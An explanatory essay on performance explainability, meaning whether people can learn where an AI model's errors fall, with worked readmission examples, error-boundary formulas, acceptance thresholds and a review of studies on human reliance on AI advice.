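# Performance explainability: can people anticipate when an AI model will be wrong?

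## What it means to know when a model will fail

A hospital doctor has to decide which patients should enter a special outpatient programme after discharge. The programme is expensive, so it should go to patients who would otherwise soon be readmitted. A machine-learning model uses each patient's record to recommend for or against enrolment, and the doctor accepts or overrides the recommendation. If the model is right about most patients but not all, the doctor needs some idea of which ones it gets wrong.

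Performance explainability is the study of whether people can know in which cases an AI model will be wrong, how they learn this, and how much knowing it improves their decisions.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the readmission case to introduce AI-advised decisions, in which an AI system recommends and a person has the last word. The work runs in a cycle:

1. A case arrives, here a patient with a record.
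2. The AI recommends an action, possibly a mistaken one.
3. The person decides, by accepting the recommendation or overriding it.
4. Feedback follows, as a gain or a loss. Its size depends on the decision, on what the best decision would have been, and on other costs such as the time spent.

The process then repeats with the next case, and the gains and losses summed over all the rounds measure how well the person and AI do together. The doctor also learns about the model in step 4. If a patient whom the model classified as safe is back within the month, the doctor has more evidence of where the model goes wrong. Real feedback is less complete than the scheme suggests, because a doctor who enrols a patient never finds out whether that patient would have stayed well without the programme. The scheme also treats trust as all or nothing, whereas in practice a recommendation may only slightly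 change a doctor's opinion.

### How it works, why it gave this answer, when it is wrong

The doctor could ask three questions about the model. The first is how it works, and an explanation might list the facts in a record that weigh most. The second is why it gave a particular answer, and the explanation might be that this patient's two earlier admissions were decisive. The third is when it is wrong. It might often err on patients who do not take their medicines, because the electronic record does not show that. Performance explainability concerns the third question.

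Most research on explainable AI addresses questions other than when a model will fail. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier surveys of the field and found that most dealt with explaining a model's predictions and very few with the model's quality.

Someone can know how a model works and still not know when it is wrong, because an error depends on the true answer as well as the model's. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, draw a yes-or-no task as two lines through a set of cases. One line separates the cases where the true answer is yes from those where it is no, and the other separates the cases the model labels yes from those it labels no. The model is wrong about the cases that fall between the lines. Even someone who knew exactly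 where the model's line was would need to know something about the true line to find those cases.

An explanation of why a model made a prediction can leave out what determines whether the prediction is reliable. *PERFEX* (Walraven, Adhikari and Veenman, 2022) illustrates this with a toy example of 300 points on a plane. It places most of the red points on the left and most of the blue ones on the right, then swaps the colours of some points in the upper part. The classifier uses only horizontal position, labelling points on the left red and points on the right blue. It labels all 200 lower points correctly, but only about 72 per cent of the 100 upper ones. Horizontal position fully explains why the classifier labelled a point red, but the label's reliability depends on vertical position. The overall accuracy, which works out at about 91 per cent, does not show this difference between the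 upper and lower points.

For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM, using a bank of questions that users might ask. The designers repeatedly ranked questions about performance at the bottom, which surprised the researchers. They doubted that lay users could interpret an accuracy figure, and some thought small differences in accuracy wouldn't matter because users would have to double-check anyway. But the same designers thought that explaining performance should show people a system's limitations, and the interviews also produced a question that wasn't in the bank, about what kind of mistakes the system is likely to make. One designer said that users of a sales inventory tool would want to focus on the cases where the prediction was likely to be wrong.

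These were designers at a single company speaking for their users, but evidence from lay people is similar. Participants in *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people affected by algorithmic decisions, also asked about likely mistakes. People seem to find a single number for overall performance unhelpful. In the research for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, a participant considering a car found model-wide performance "too general" and wanted to know about the particular driving situation.

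"Performance explainability" is not a standard term. *A Performance-Explainability Framework to Benchmark Machine Learning Methods* (2020) uses almost the same words for something else, a scheme that rates methods on both their performance and their explainability. Researchers who study when models err have several names for the subject. Bansal and colleagues write of a person's mental model of the error boundary, which separates the cases a model gets right from those it gets wrong. They want such boundaries to be predictable, and "error predictability" is another name in use. Walraven and colleagues offer "performance explanations", and Paterakis and colleagues include "quality explainability" in a larger scheme. These names don't all refer to the same thing, since a performance explanation is a text or chart that a developer provides in the hope of giving someone a mental model.

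### Mental models and reliance

In psychology, a mental model is a simplified picture of a system that a person uses to understand it and predict what it will do. The picture can be useful without being right. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a literature review, repeats the psychologist Donald Norman's example of people who press a calculator's clear key many more times than necessary, which works for them without their really understanding how the calculator works.

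Research on AI advice uses the term more narrowly, for a person's working belief about which cases the AI will get right. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) describes it as a person's sense of when an AI is most accurate and when it is most likely to fail. Bansal and colleagues write the simplest version as a function, m: x′ → {T, F}, where x′ is the features of a case that the person can see. The output is T if the person trusts the AI to get the case right and F if not. The person and the model need not use the same features. For example, a doctor may know whether a patient takes the prescribed tablets, while the model may have the latest test results and trends. A richer version would return a probability instead of a yes or no, and could also use the AI's answer and stated confidence as inputs.

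A better mental model matters only if it raises team performance, meaning the quality of the final decisions the person and AI make together, after accounting for the effort of checking. The easier standard for a team is that the person does better with the AI than without it. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that many studies meet this standard because the AI was more accurate than the people, who could have improved by always following it. That raises the question of why a person should stay in the process, apart from legal and ethical reasons. The harder standard is complementarity, where the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. Some experiments have met it, but in others the AI would have done better by itself.

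Steyvers and Kumar separate two reasons a person and an AI may fall short when they work together. The first is that they may have nothing to add to each other, because one is far more accurate and they tend to make the same mistakes. The second is that they could gain from working together, but the person follows the AI in the wrong cases. Knowledge of the AI's errors could fix only the second problem.

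People can misjudge when to follow an AI in two ways. Overreliance means accepting the AI when it is wrong, as when the doctor keeps a patient out of the programme on the model's mistaken advice and the patient is back within weeks. Underreliance means rejecting the AI when it is right, as when the doctor overrides sound advice and gives a costly place to someone who would have been fine. The same doctor can make both mistakes, and telling that doctor to trust the model more, or less, would reduce one but increase the other. Some writers define these terms differently. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, written for people who train clinicians, uses "overreliance" for seeking or following AI input that adds nothing and "overtrust" for accepting advice without scrutiny.

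### Before the answer and after it

Anticipating a model's error means expecting it before seeing the answer, while detecting one means recognising it in an answer the model has already given. For example, a doctor knows that a patient has stopped taking her tablets and that the model has no record of this, and so decides, before seeing the model's recommendation, to judge the case unaided. A surgeon detects an error after reading a model's report of one fracture on a hip X-ray, looking at the film and finding a second.

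A model's errors are easier to detect when the person could have done the task alone. Chen and colleagues contrast tasks in which people already know the right answer and the model imitates them, such as recognising objects, with tasks in which people do not know it, such as predicting who will reoffend. A person who sees the model's answer can spot a mistake at once in object recognition, but not in predicting reoffending. When only two answers are possible, knowing that the model's answer is wrong means knowing the right one, so detecting its errors is as hard as the task itself. Predicting readmission is such a task, since nobody in the clinic knows yet who will return. Anticipating errors requires less knowledge, because the doctor can know that the model is unreliable for patients who skip their medicines without knowing whether this patient will return.

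The answers themselves may give no warning. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven current AI systems on 32 real patient cases. None of the failing answers expressed doubt, requested better imaging or declined the case, including those on a hip film where all seven systems missed a hidden second fracture. In one multiple-choice case, all seven picked the correct option, but three had misread the image. A clinician who checked only the final choice would not have noticed those errors.

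The failures clustered by case. Of the 32 cases, 11 were solved by none of the seven systems, 20 (including those 11) by at most one, and only one by all seven. This is fairly encouraging, because if the difficulty lies in the clinical material, a clinician might learn to recognise difficult cases beforehand, whichever system is in use. However, the benchmark collects edge cases on which models fail, so its failure rates do not apply to an ordinary clinic.

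Anticipating an error can be hard to distinguish from detecting one. For example, a doctor may have learned that the model is unreliable only when it recommends against the programme, but can use that knowledge only after seeing the recommendation.

### From autopilots to AI advice

Psychologists and engineers met the same problem earlier, in cockpits and factories. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, opens with examples of people who relied on machines too much or too little. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills did the opposite and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See use the older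 terms "misuse" and "disuse", which correspond roughly to overreliance and underreliance.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour that may follow from it. They want trust to match what the system can do, and they call this match calibration, a word that in machine learning usually refers to a model's stated confidence. A person's trust can match a system on average without helping them tell cases apart, so Lee and See add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function, time or situation instead of the whole system. A doctor who trusts the readmission model equally for every patient has low specificity, even if that level of trust is right on average. Knowing where a model errs is close to what Lee and See mean by high specificity.

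A 1993 experiment counts against the idea that people who trust automation are simply careless. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, while the others caught 18.7 per cent.

The review also contains an earlier version of the three questions about a model. Lee and See, following work from 1992, distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust. "Performance" covers what the automation does and how reliably, "process" covers how it operates, and "purpose" covers why its designers built it. In their account, performance depends on the task and the situation, so asking about it comes close to asking when a system errs.

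The idea also draws on research on human teams. In 1993 Converse, Cannon-Bowers and Salas proposed that a team works better when its members have similar mental models of the task and of one another, because each can then predict what the others will need and do. The 2022 review of shared mental models reports support for this, including a field study of 71 military combat teams in which similarity predicted performance. But team members can all share the same false belief, so researchers also measure how accurate their mental models are. Accuracy is the measure that matters for a person with an AI adviser, because a doctor, for example, needs to know where the AI fails but doesn't need to reason the way it does.

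*Beyond Accuracy* brought the two lines of research together by asking whether people can learn an AI's error boundary and what makes it easy or hard to learn. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* treats this as a formal version of calibrated trust and notes that members of a military coalition may have to use a partner's AI system on unfamiliar data without having trained with it, and so have no chance to learn its errors from experience.

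In *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) argue that people approach generative AI with mental models drawn from older, deterministic machines or from working with other people. They argue that both kinds of model mislead, because generative AI combines superhuman results on some tasks with brittle failures on others. Little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error, according to *Navigating AI Errors*, a human-factors paper from July 2026.

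## The error boundary and what makes it learnable

Bansal and colleagues define an error boundary as a function, f: (x, h(x)) → {T, F}, that returns T if the model's answer is right and F if it is wrong. Here x is a case, such as a patient's record, h is the model, and h(x) is its answer for that case. Our example is a model that predicts whether each of six invented patients will be back in hospital within a month.

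| Patient | Age | Blood pressure | Model's prediction | Model's confidence | What happened | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | high | will return | 90% | returned | T |
| 2 | old | low | will return | 60% | returned | T |
| 3 | old | high | won't return | 70% | stayed well | T |
| 4 | young | high | won't return | 85% | stayed well | T |
| 5 | young | low | won't return | 95% | returned | F |
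| 6 | young | low | will return | 65% | stayed well | F |

The model is wrong about patients 5 and 6, who are both young and have low blood pressure, so the error boundary separates them from patients 1 to 4. The decision boundary instead separates the patients the model predicts will return (1, 2 and 6) from those it predicts won't (3, 4 and 5), with one error on each side.

Average accuracy is four out of six, and it would be the same if the model had been wrong about patients 1 and 3 instead. The confidence score is the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and it can be badly wrong. This model was most confident about patient 5, whom it got wrong, and least confident about patient 2, whom it got right. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) warns that methods based on confidence scores make it hard to spot "unknown-unknowns",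 the errors a model makes while confident.

The doctor's mental model, m, returns the same two values but can differ from f. A doctor might conclude from patients 5 and 6 that the AI model fails on young people in general. That doctor would then reject the AI model's correct answer about patient 4.

As long as every case has a right answer, the error boundary f exists, even if only as a long list of cases showing whether the model is right on each. Nobody could learn such a list, and it would not cover new cases. People need a short description that does, such as "young with low blood pressure". Bansal and colleagues name two properties of the boundary and one of the task that affect how easily people find such a description.

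### Parsimony, stochasticity and dimensionality

Parsimony is how simple a description of the errors can be. To measure it, Bansal and colleagues write the description as a logical formula. A literal is a statement about one feature, such as "age = young". A conjunction joins literals with "and", and a formula can list several conjunctions with "or" between them. The errors in the table fit a formula with one conjunction and two literals:

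(age = young and blood pressure = low)

A model might instead err on older patients with high blood pressure as well as younger ones with low blood pressure. That takes two conjunctions of two literals each:

(age = old and blood pressure = high) or (age = young and blood pressure = low)

This boundary is less parsimonious, so the doctor now has to remember two groups. It is also harder to discover by looking at one feature at a time. If the four combinations of age and blood pressure are equally common, the model errs on half of the old patients and half of the young ones, so knowing only a patient's age doesn't help the doctor predict an error. The same is true of blood pressure.

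Adding a conjunction to the formula adds another group of errors, while adding a literal to a conjunction narrows an existing group. For example, "young, with low blood pressure and diabetes" covers fewer patients than "young with low blood pressure". Bansal and colleagues chose this kind of formula because it let them vary complexity in their experiments, and they acknowledge that a real model's errors could take any form.

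Stochasticity is how random errors remain given the features a person can see. The letter f now stands for the formula that describes the errors, as it does in the original paper. Stochasticity is described by two probabilities, P(err|f), the chance of an error when a case fits the formula, and P(err|not f), the chance when it doesn't. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are young with low blood pressure. Four models could then differ as follows.

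| Chance of error in the group | Chance of error outside it | Errors in the group | Errors outside it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 200 | 0 | 80% |
| 90% | 0% | 180 | 0 | 82% |
| 85% | 15% | 170 | 120 | 71% |
| 20% | 20% | 40 | 160 | 80% |

When the probability of error is 100 per cent inside the group and 0 per cent outside it, the boundary is non-stochastic. A doctor who knows the formula can override the model inside the group and accept its answers elsewhere, without ever accepting a wrong answer or overriding a right one. If the probability inside the group is 90 per cent, the model is slightly more accurate, but the same policy overrides 20 right answers. Bansal and colleagues call this boundary one-sided because all the errors still fall inside the group.

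The model with probabilities of 85 and 15 per cent has a two-sided boundary. Even a doctor who knows the formula will accept 120 wrong answers from this model. The formula is also harder to learn, because each error outside the group looks like evidence against it. When both probabilities are 20 per cent, age and blood pressure don't help a doctor predict the model's errors, even though the model is exactly as accurate as the one with the clean boundary.

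A simpler description can make errors look more random. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 patients are young, and among them the model always fails on the 200 with low blood pressure and on no others. A doctor who remembers only that the model fails on young patients has a shorter rule, but it is right for only half of them. Developers may face a similar choice, because making an error boundary more parsimonious might also make it more stochastic, as Bansal and colleagues note.

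Task dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case. If the only features are age and blood pressure, and each has two values, four possible formulas join one literal about each. With ten such features, there are 180 formulas with two literals, and far more formulas are possible if the errors form several groups. An extra feature may make the model more accurate but its errors harder for a person to learn. In the experiments that varied these properties, people did best with boundaries that Bansal summarized as "simple and deterministic".

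### Why errors look random

Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why an error boundary may be stochastic. One is generalization. Developers often prefer a simple model that fits most past cases to a complicated one that fits every fluke, and the simple model makes errors on cases close to its decision boundary. A readmission model might be right about most patients with low blood pressure but wrong about some near its cut-off. A doctor who thinks of blood pressure only as "low" or "high" would see these errors as scattered exceptions.

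Another reason is representation mismatch, where the person and the model use different features. Suppose a model fails on young patients with low blood pressure unless their record contains a recent blood test, and one in ten of these patients has had one. A doctor who can't see whether a patient has had the test will find the model right for one in ten of them, but can't tell which ones. If the screen showed whether there was a recent test, the same errors would follow an exact rule. Stochasticity therefore depends on what the person can see as well as on the model.

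The mismatch can also help the person. A doctor who knows which patients skip their tablets may see a pattern in errors that look scattered in the electronic records.

The remaining source is chance in the outcome. Two patients may be alike in every respect, yet only one returns to hospital. A model that gives both the same prediction must be wrong about one of them. Bansal and colleagues explain this source partly by missing features and a poor understanding of how features interact, but those are not strictly chance, since a hospital could start recording a missing feature. If the outcome really is random, people can learn only how often the model will be wrong.

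### When right and wrong do not divide the cases

The definition of f assumes that a model gives one answer to each case and that the answer is either right or wrong. A language model often breaks the first assumption because it usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also mentions floating-point arithmetic, in which small rounding differences can change the output. The function f can still mark each answer right or wrong, because h(x) is one of its inputs, but it no longer sorts the questions into two groups.

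Each question has a probability of being answered correctly, instead of a yes or no. Researchers often report this probability with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k is the chance that all of them are. If a model gets a question right 90 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99 per cent, while pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Pass@k is useful to someone who can recognise a right answer among several attempts, while someone who has to rely on the model every time needs pass^k.

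In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of consistency in 18 models, using 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the models see some coffee mugs and have to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, they have to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four, with an original question and three variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants change the wording, objects or layout.

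The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 86 per cent. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent.

Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time has only an 89 per cent chance of getting four independent tries all right. The score also combines two kinds of unreliability. If a model always fails one variant and passes the other three, a user might learn the boundary between them. If it fails a different variant each time, the user can learn only how often it fails.

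Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The main kinds, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31 per cent) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). But the presence of a picture is not enough to predict an error. Of the 544 prompts, 316 include a picture, and even if all the errors of the five best models fell on those prompts, the models would still get about 93 per cent of them right. A user who overrode the models whenever a prompt included a picture would mostly be rejecting right answers.

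These error rates don't apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. They also required failures to look absurd, which selects for errors that users would not expect.

The other assumption fails for essays, because there may be no fact about whether an essay is right. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews research showing that human graders don't settle the question reliably. In studies from 1912 and 1913, teachers who graded identical exams gave marks dozens of points apart. In a British medical examination, the examiner's strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. In a computing education study, 28 graders using the same rubric showed almost no agreement, and they were inconsistent when they regraded the same work.

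For an essay, then, f needs a third input, the standard or the judge. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) replaces right and wrong with "validity", a measurable result that someone wants from the system. Its example is a marketing speech, where validity is the number of audience members who later buy the product. For a student's essay, validity could be the mark from a particular teacher, and the user would forecast a range of marks instead of a yes or no. When people judge validity, their inconsistency adds to any randomness in the model. Parts of an essay can still have an ordinary error boundary, such as whether a date is right or a cited book exists.

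A long task, such as a change to a large computer program, can go wrong at many points. Rojas points out that small chances of error add up. If the steps are independent and each succeeds 98 per cent of the time, a task of 35 steps will fail more often than not. At 96 per cent, a task of 17 steps will.

A curve can replace the yes or no by giving the chance of success for tasks of different lengths. Zhou and colleagues describe research on software and cybersecurity tasks in which the key feature was how long a human expert would need. The AI's chance of success fell along a smooth S-shaped curve as the logarithm of that time increased. This gives users a simple guide based on a single feature, but it gives only a probability.

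The curve doesn't show where in the task an error will occur or how bad it will be. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the whole sequence of actions as well as the final result, and notes that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. For a user watching an agent work, the closest equivalent to f would mark each action as right or wrong given what had happened so far.

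### Predictable AI

Zhou and colleagues use probabilities of this kind to define predictability in general, as part of a research programme they call Predictable AI. They write p_s(V | i) for the probability that a system s achieves a validity V on a case i. A predictor, written p̂, estimates this probability before the system runs, without having to foresee what the system will do. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car wants to know whether it will arrive safely and doesn't need to predict every turn of the wheel.

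They then define unpredictability, Q, as the smallest average error that any predictor of a given kind can achieve:

Q = the minimum, over all p̂ in F, of the average of S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)

Here u is the user, v is what happened, and F is the set of predictors considered, such as all formulas that use at most two features. S is a penalty for a bad forecast. One common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

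The readmission example shows how Q depends on F. Here the model errs on 90 per cent of the 200 young patients with low blood pressure and on nobody else, and 400 of the 1,000 patients are again assumed to be young.

- A predictor that sees no features can only forecast an 82 per cent chance of a right answer for everyone. Its average penalty is 0.148.
- A predictor that sees age can forecast 55 per cent for the young and 100 per cent for the old, which reduces the penalty to 0.099.
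- A predictor that sees age and blood pressure can forecast 10 per cent for the group and 100 per cent for everyone else. The penalty falls to 0.018.

The model makes the same errors throughout. The last 0.018 is the stochasticity that remains after both features are known, and only another feature could reduce it. Zhou and colleagues call uncertainty "epistemic" if more information or a better predictor could remove it, and "aleatoric" if nothing could.

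Zhou and colleagues illustrate the value of predictability with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average validity of 62.5 per cent. One system's failures depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on fog. Two more depend on both. The last two fail in patterns that no simple rule about bends and fog can capture. Passengers could decide when to use the first four by checking the map and the weather, but with the last two they would risk an unforeseen failure on every trip.

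The predictor can be a person, the system itself or a separate model, which Zhou and colleagues call an assessor. In one experiment, researchers trained a small assessor to predict when versions of the language model GPT-3 would fail at reformatting messy data. They rejected every case with an estimated chance of success below 1 per cent. This avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the right answers, so accuracy on the remaining cases rose from 55 to 69 per cent. A separate model can therefore partly predict a model's errors, whether or not users can.

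A simple model's errors can still be hard to predict. Suppose the readmission model predicted that no patient would return. Anyone could foresee its answers, but it would be wrong about exactly the patients who did return, so anticipating its errors would require predicting who will return, which is the original problem.

Zhou and colleagues argue that predictability "should be prioritised over performance". They raise an obvious objection themselves, which is that a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. Their example is a system that sorts customer complaints into five departments and always picks a wrong one. Staff would know for certain that each answer was wrong, but they would still have four departments to choose from. (With only two departments, they could reverse every answer and always be right.)

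They respond by looking for a balance between predictability and performance. They define a "validity envelope" as the largest set of cases on which average validity is at least ω and the average penalty for predicting it is at most σ. For the readmission model with the clean boundary, the 800 patients outside the group meet any such standard. A system that always fails has no envelope for any ω above zero.

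This deals with the objection, but only by making good performance part of the goal again. It supports Zhou and colleagues' weaker claim that a more predictable system is preferable if all else is equal. Often it isn't. In a competition for AI agents on navigation tasks, an entrant called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a plot of accuracy against predictability could favour Juohmaru, but such a plot can't rank two systems when each is better on one axis. The choice depends on how serious a failure would be and on who or what would handle the cases that the more predictable system is known to fail.

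## When to accept and when to take over: the argument and its conditions

Suppose a doctor knows that the readmission model is right about only 70 per cent of young patients with low blood pressure. Whether to accept its recommendation for one of them depends on how accurate the doctor would be without it. The doctor should usually take over if they would be right about 90 per cent of such patients, but should leave the decision to the model if they would be right about only half. The choice also depends on how much the decision matters and how long it would take to make.

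### The acceptance rule

Let G be the gain from a right decision and L the loss from a wrong one, both written as positive numbers. Let p be the probability that the AI is right on this case and q the probability that the person would be right without it. The cost to the person of doing the case, mostly in time, is c. On average, the two choices are worth:

- Accept: pG − (1 − p)L, which equals p(G + L) − L
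- Do it oneself: qG − (1 − q)L − c, which equals q(G + L) − L − c

Both contain −L, which cancels. Dividing the rest by G + L gives the rule. Accept when

p > q − c/(G + L)

For example, a doctor might gain 100 points for a right decision, lose 100 for a wrong one, and lose 20 for doing the case herself. Then c/(G + L) is 0.1, and a doctor who is right 75 per cent of the time should accept the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right is above 65 per cent. The answer can be worth accepting even when it is slightly less likely to be right than the doctor's, because accepting it saves time.

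If G and L both rise to 1,000 and the cost stays at 20, the threshold rises to 74 per cent. It never exceeds the doctor's own accuracy of 75 per cent, however high the stakes. Steyvers and Kumar describe research in which people preferred to rely on humans rather than AI when the consequences were serious. The rule supports that preference only where the human is more likely to be right than the AI.

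Sometimes the person has a safe alternative that gains nothing and loses nothing, such as putting off the decision. Accepting then has to be worth more than zero, so the rule becomes

p > L/(G + L)

The person's own accuracy no longer matters, and higher losses do call for more caution. If a wrong decision loses four times as much as a right one gains, the AI needs to be right more than 80 per cent of the time. If it loses nine times as much, the threshold is 90 per cent. Bansal and colleagues pay participants in their experiments according to this pattern.

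In both rules, p is the AI's chance of being right on the case at hand. Someone who knows only the AI's average accuracy has to use the same p for every case, and if q and the stakes don't vary either, that person should accept everything or nothing under the rule. Someone who knows the error boundary can treat cases differently, but this knowledge affects decisions only if p falls below the threshold for some cases and not for others. A doctor with a threshold of 65 per cent gains nothing from learning that the AI is right about 95 per cent of old patients and 80 per cent of young ones, because both figures are above the threshold and the doctor should accept in both groups.

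In some tasks, a person can also check the answer with little effort. Testing a computer program, for example, is usually easier than writing it. Suppose a check subtracts k points from the payoff and always reveals a wrong answer, after which the person does the task alone. Checking is better than accepting when (1 − p)[q(G + L) − c] > k, and better than taking over at once when p[(1 − q)(G + L) + c] > k. With the same G, L and c as before and k = 10, a person who is right 75 per cent of the time should accept when p is above 92 per cent, take over when it is below 14 per cent, and check in between. This range is so wide only because k is small and the check is perfect. For a yes-or-no prediction such as readmission, checking the answer amounts to doing the case again, so the person can only accept or take over.

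### A worked example

An AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. Of its 100 errors, 80 fall among 120 cases that a person can recognize, such as those of patients who don't take their tablets. The AI is right on a third of those 120 cases, but on about 98 per cent of the other 880. The person is right 75 per cent of the time on every kind of case, except in the fourth row of the table.

| What the person does | Right answers from the person | Right answers from the AI | Total |
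|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Takes over the 120 recognizable cases | 90 | 860 | 950 |
| Takes over 120 cases at random | 90 | 792 | 882 |
| Takes over the 120 recognizable cases, but is right on only 30% of them | 36 | 860 | 896 |
| Does everything alone | 750 | 0 | 750 |

A person who would get 750 right alone raises the AI's total from 900 to 950 by taking over the recognizable cases, so the team does better than either member. Taking over the same number of cases at random would lower the total to 882, so knowing which cases to take over adds 68 right answers.

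Taking over helps only if the person is right on more than a third of the recognizable cases. At 30 per cent, the team gets 896 cases right, fewer than the AI would get right alone.

Another AI might get 930 of the 1,000 cases right, with errors so scattered that no visible feature separates them from its right answers. A person who is right 75 per cent of the time should then accept every answer, and the team gets 930 right. The team with the less accurate AI gets 20 more right. It also scores higher if each right decision earns 100 points, each wrong one loses 100 and each case taken over loses 20. But someone who is right on fewer than 58 per cent of the 120 recognizable cases would get more right answers with the 93 per cent AI.

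### Five premises and the objections to them

The example assumes everything that the argument for learning an AI's errors needs:

1. The AI errs much more often on some cases than on others.
2. The person can recognize those cases.
3. The person does better on them than the AI does.
4. Recognizing them costs less than it saves.
5. People act on what they know.

There is evidence that medical AI's errors cluster. The seven systems in *ClinEdge*, for example, tended to fail on the same cases. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham tested 21 language models on 29 standard cases during 2025. All the models gave the right final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time, but they were poor at listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. Arya Rao, the study's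 lead author, told Mass General Brigham that the models struggle at the start of a case, when there is little information. A doctor could use that pattern to anticipate errors, because it is easy to see how much is known about a patient.

The argument needs only some group of cases in which p is currently below the threshold, and that group doesn't have to be large or permanent. The Mass General Brigham results show that a high average score can hide a weak spot. As an AI improves, though, users may have fewer patterns to learn, because developers look for them too. Once developers have fixed the failures that anyone can recognize, the remaining errors may be scattered. There is some evidence of such patterns fading. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes uncertainty and lists of possible diagnoses as weaknesses of earlier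 language models, and quotes a hospital's chief clinical officer on how much has improved.

Even if an AI's errors cluster, the people who most need its help often know the least about the task, so they seem likely to have trouble noticing where the AI fails. This is a serious problem for detecting errors but a smaller one for anticipating them, which takes less knowledge of the task.

Recognition also doesn't have to be perfect. In the worked example, taking over a recognizable case adds about 0.42 right answers on average, while taking over an ordinary case by mistake loses about 0.23. A person who took over all 120 recognizable cases could also take over almost 220 ordinary ones before losing all the accuracy gained, but would waste a lot of time on them.

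Steyvers and Kumar describe encouraging research by Tejeda and colleagues, in which participants made many decisions with an AI's advice. How much they relied on it depended on their own confidence, the AI's stated confidence and its overall performance, and their strategy was close to the best possible one. In other studies that Steyvers and Kumar report, people adjusted their reliance without being told the right answers, by checking the AI against cases in which they felt sure of themselves. The weakness of this method is that people who are confidently wrong will trust the AI less when it is right.

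Perhaps the most doubtful premise is that the person does better where the AI does badly. Cases may be hard for the AI because they are hard for everyone, as when a fracture barely shows on an X-ray. A doctor who recognizes that such an X-ray is difficult may still read it no better than the AI. But the person only has to do better than the AI on those particular cases, which in the worked example means being right on more than a third of them. People are most likely to do so when they know something that the AI doesn't.

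Recognizing the cases also takes effort, because the person has to look at all 1,000 to find the 120. With the same point values, 50 more right answers add 10,000 points, since each turns a loss of 100 into a gain of 100. Subtracting 2,400 for the effort of doing the 120 cases leaves 7,600, so looking is worthwhile if the effort amounts to less than 7.6 points per case. If the AI improves to 990 right, and 8 of its 10 errors fall among 12 recognizable cases, the net gain falls to a tenth and the limit drops to 0.76 points per case. As an AI gets better, watching for its failures remains worthwhile only if watching also takes less effort.

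Deciding when to take over can become easier, because a simple rule takes little effort to apply once learned, and software can flag the relevant cases. The errors that remain may also be unusually harmful. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) give radiology and bail decisions as examples of work where a rare error can do great harm. They argue that people may be worth including if they prevent some of those errors, even when the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average.

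Finally, someone can know that an AI is unreliable on a case and follow it anyway. In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, a proposal for measuring how well people work with AI, Lee (2026) argues that people's stated trust often doesn't match their behaviour. A user who reports low trust may still follow the AI because of time pressure, workload or what the organization expects. Lee therefore recommends measuring behaviour from records of each decision, including how often people accept a wrong answer from the AI and how often they change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's.

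Lee also compares the team with an imaginary judge who always picks the better of the person's first answer and the AI's. In the worked example, if the person is right on 75 per cent of the AI's errors, this judge would get 975 cases right. The team with 950 falls 25 short because it accepts 15 scattered errors that the person would have avoided and takes over 10 cases that the AI had right and the person gets wrong. The judge knows the right answers, so nobody could be expected to reach 975, and Lee treats this score as an upper bound rather than a target.

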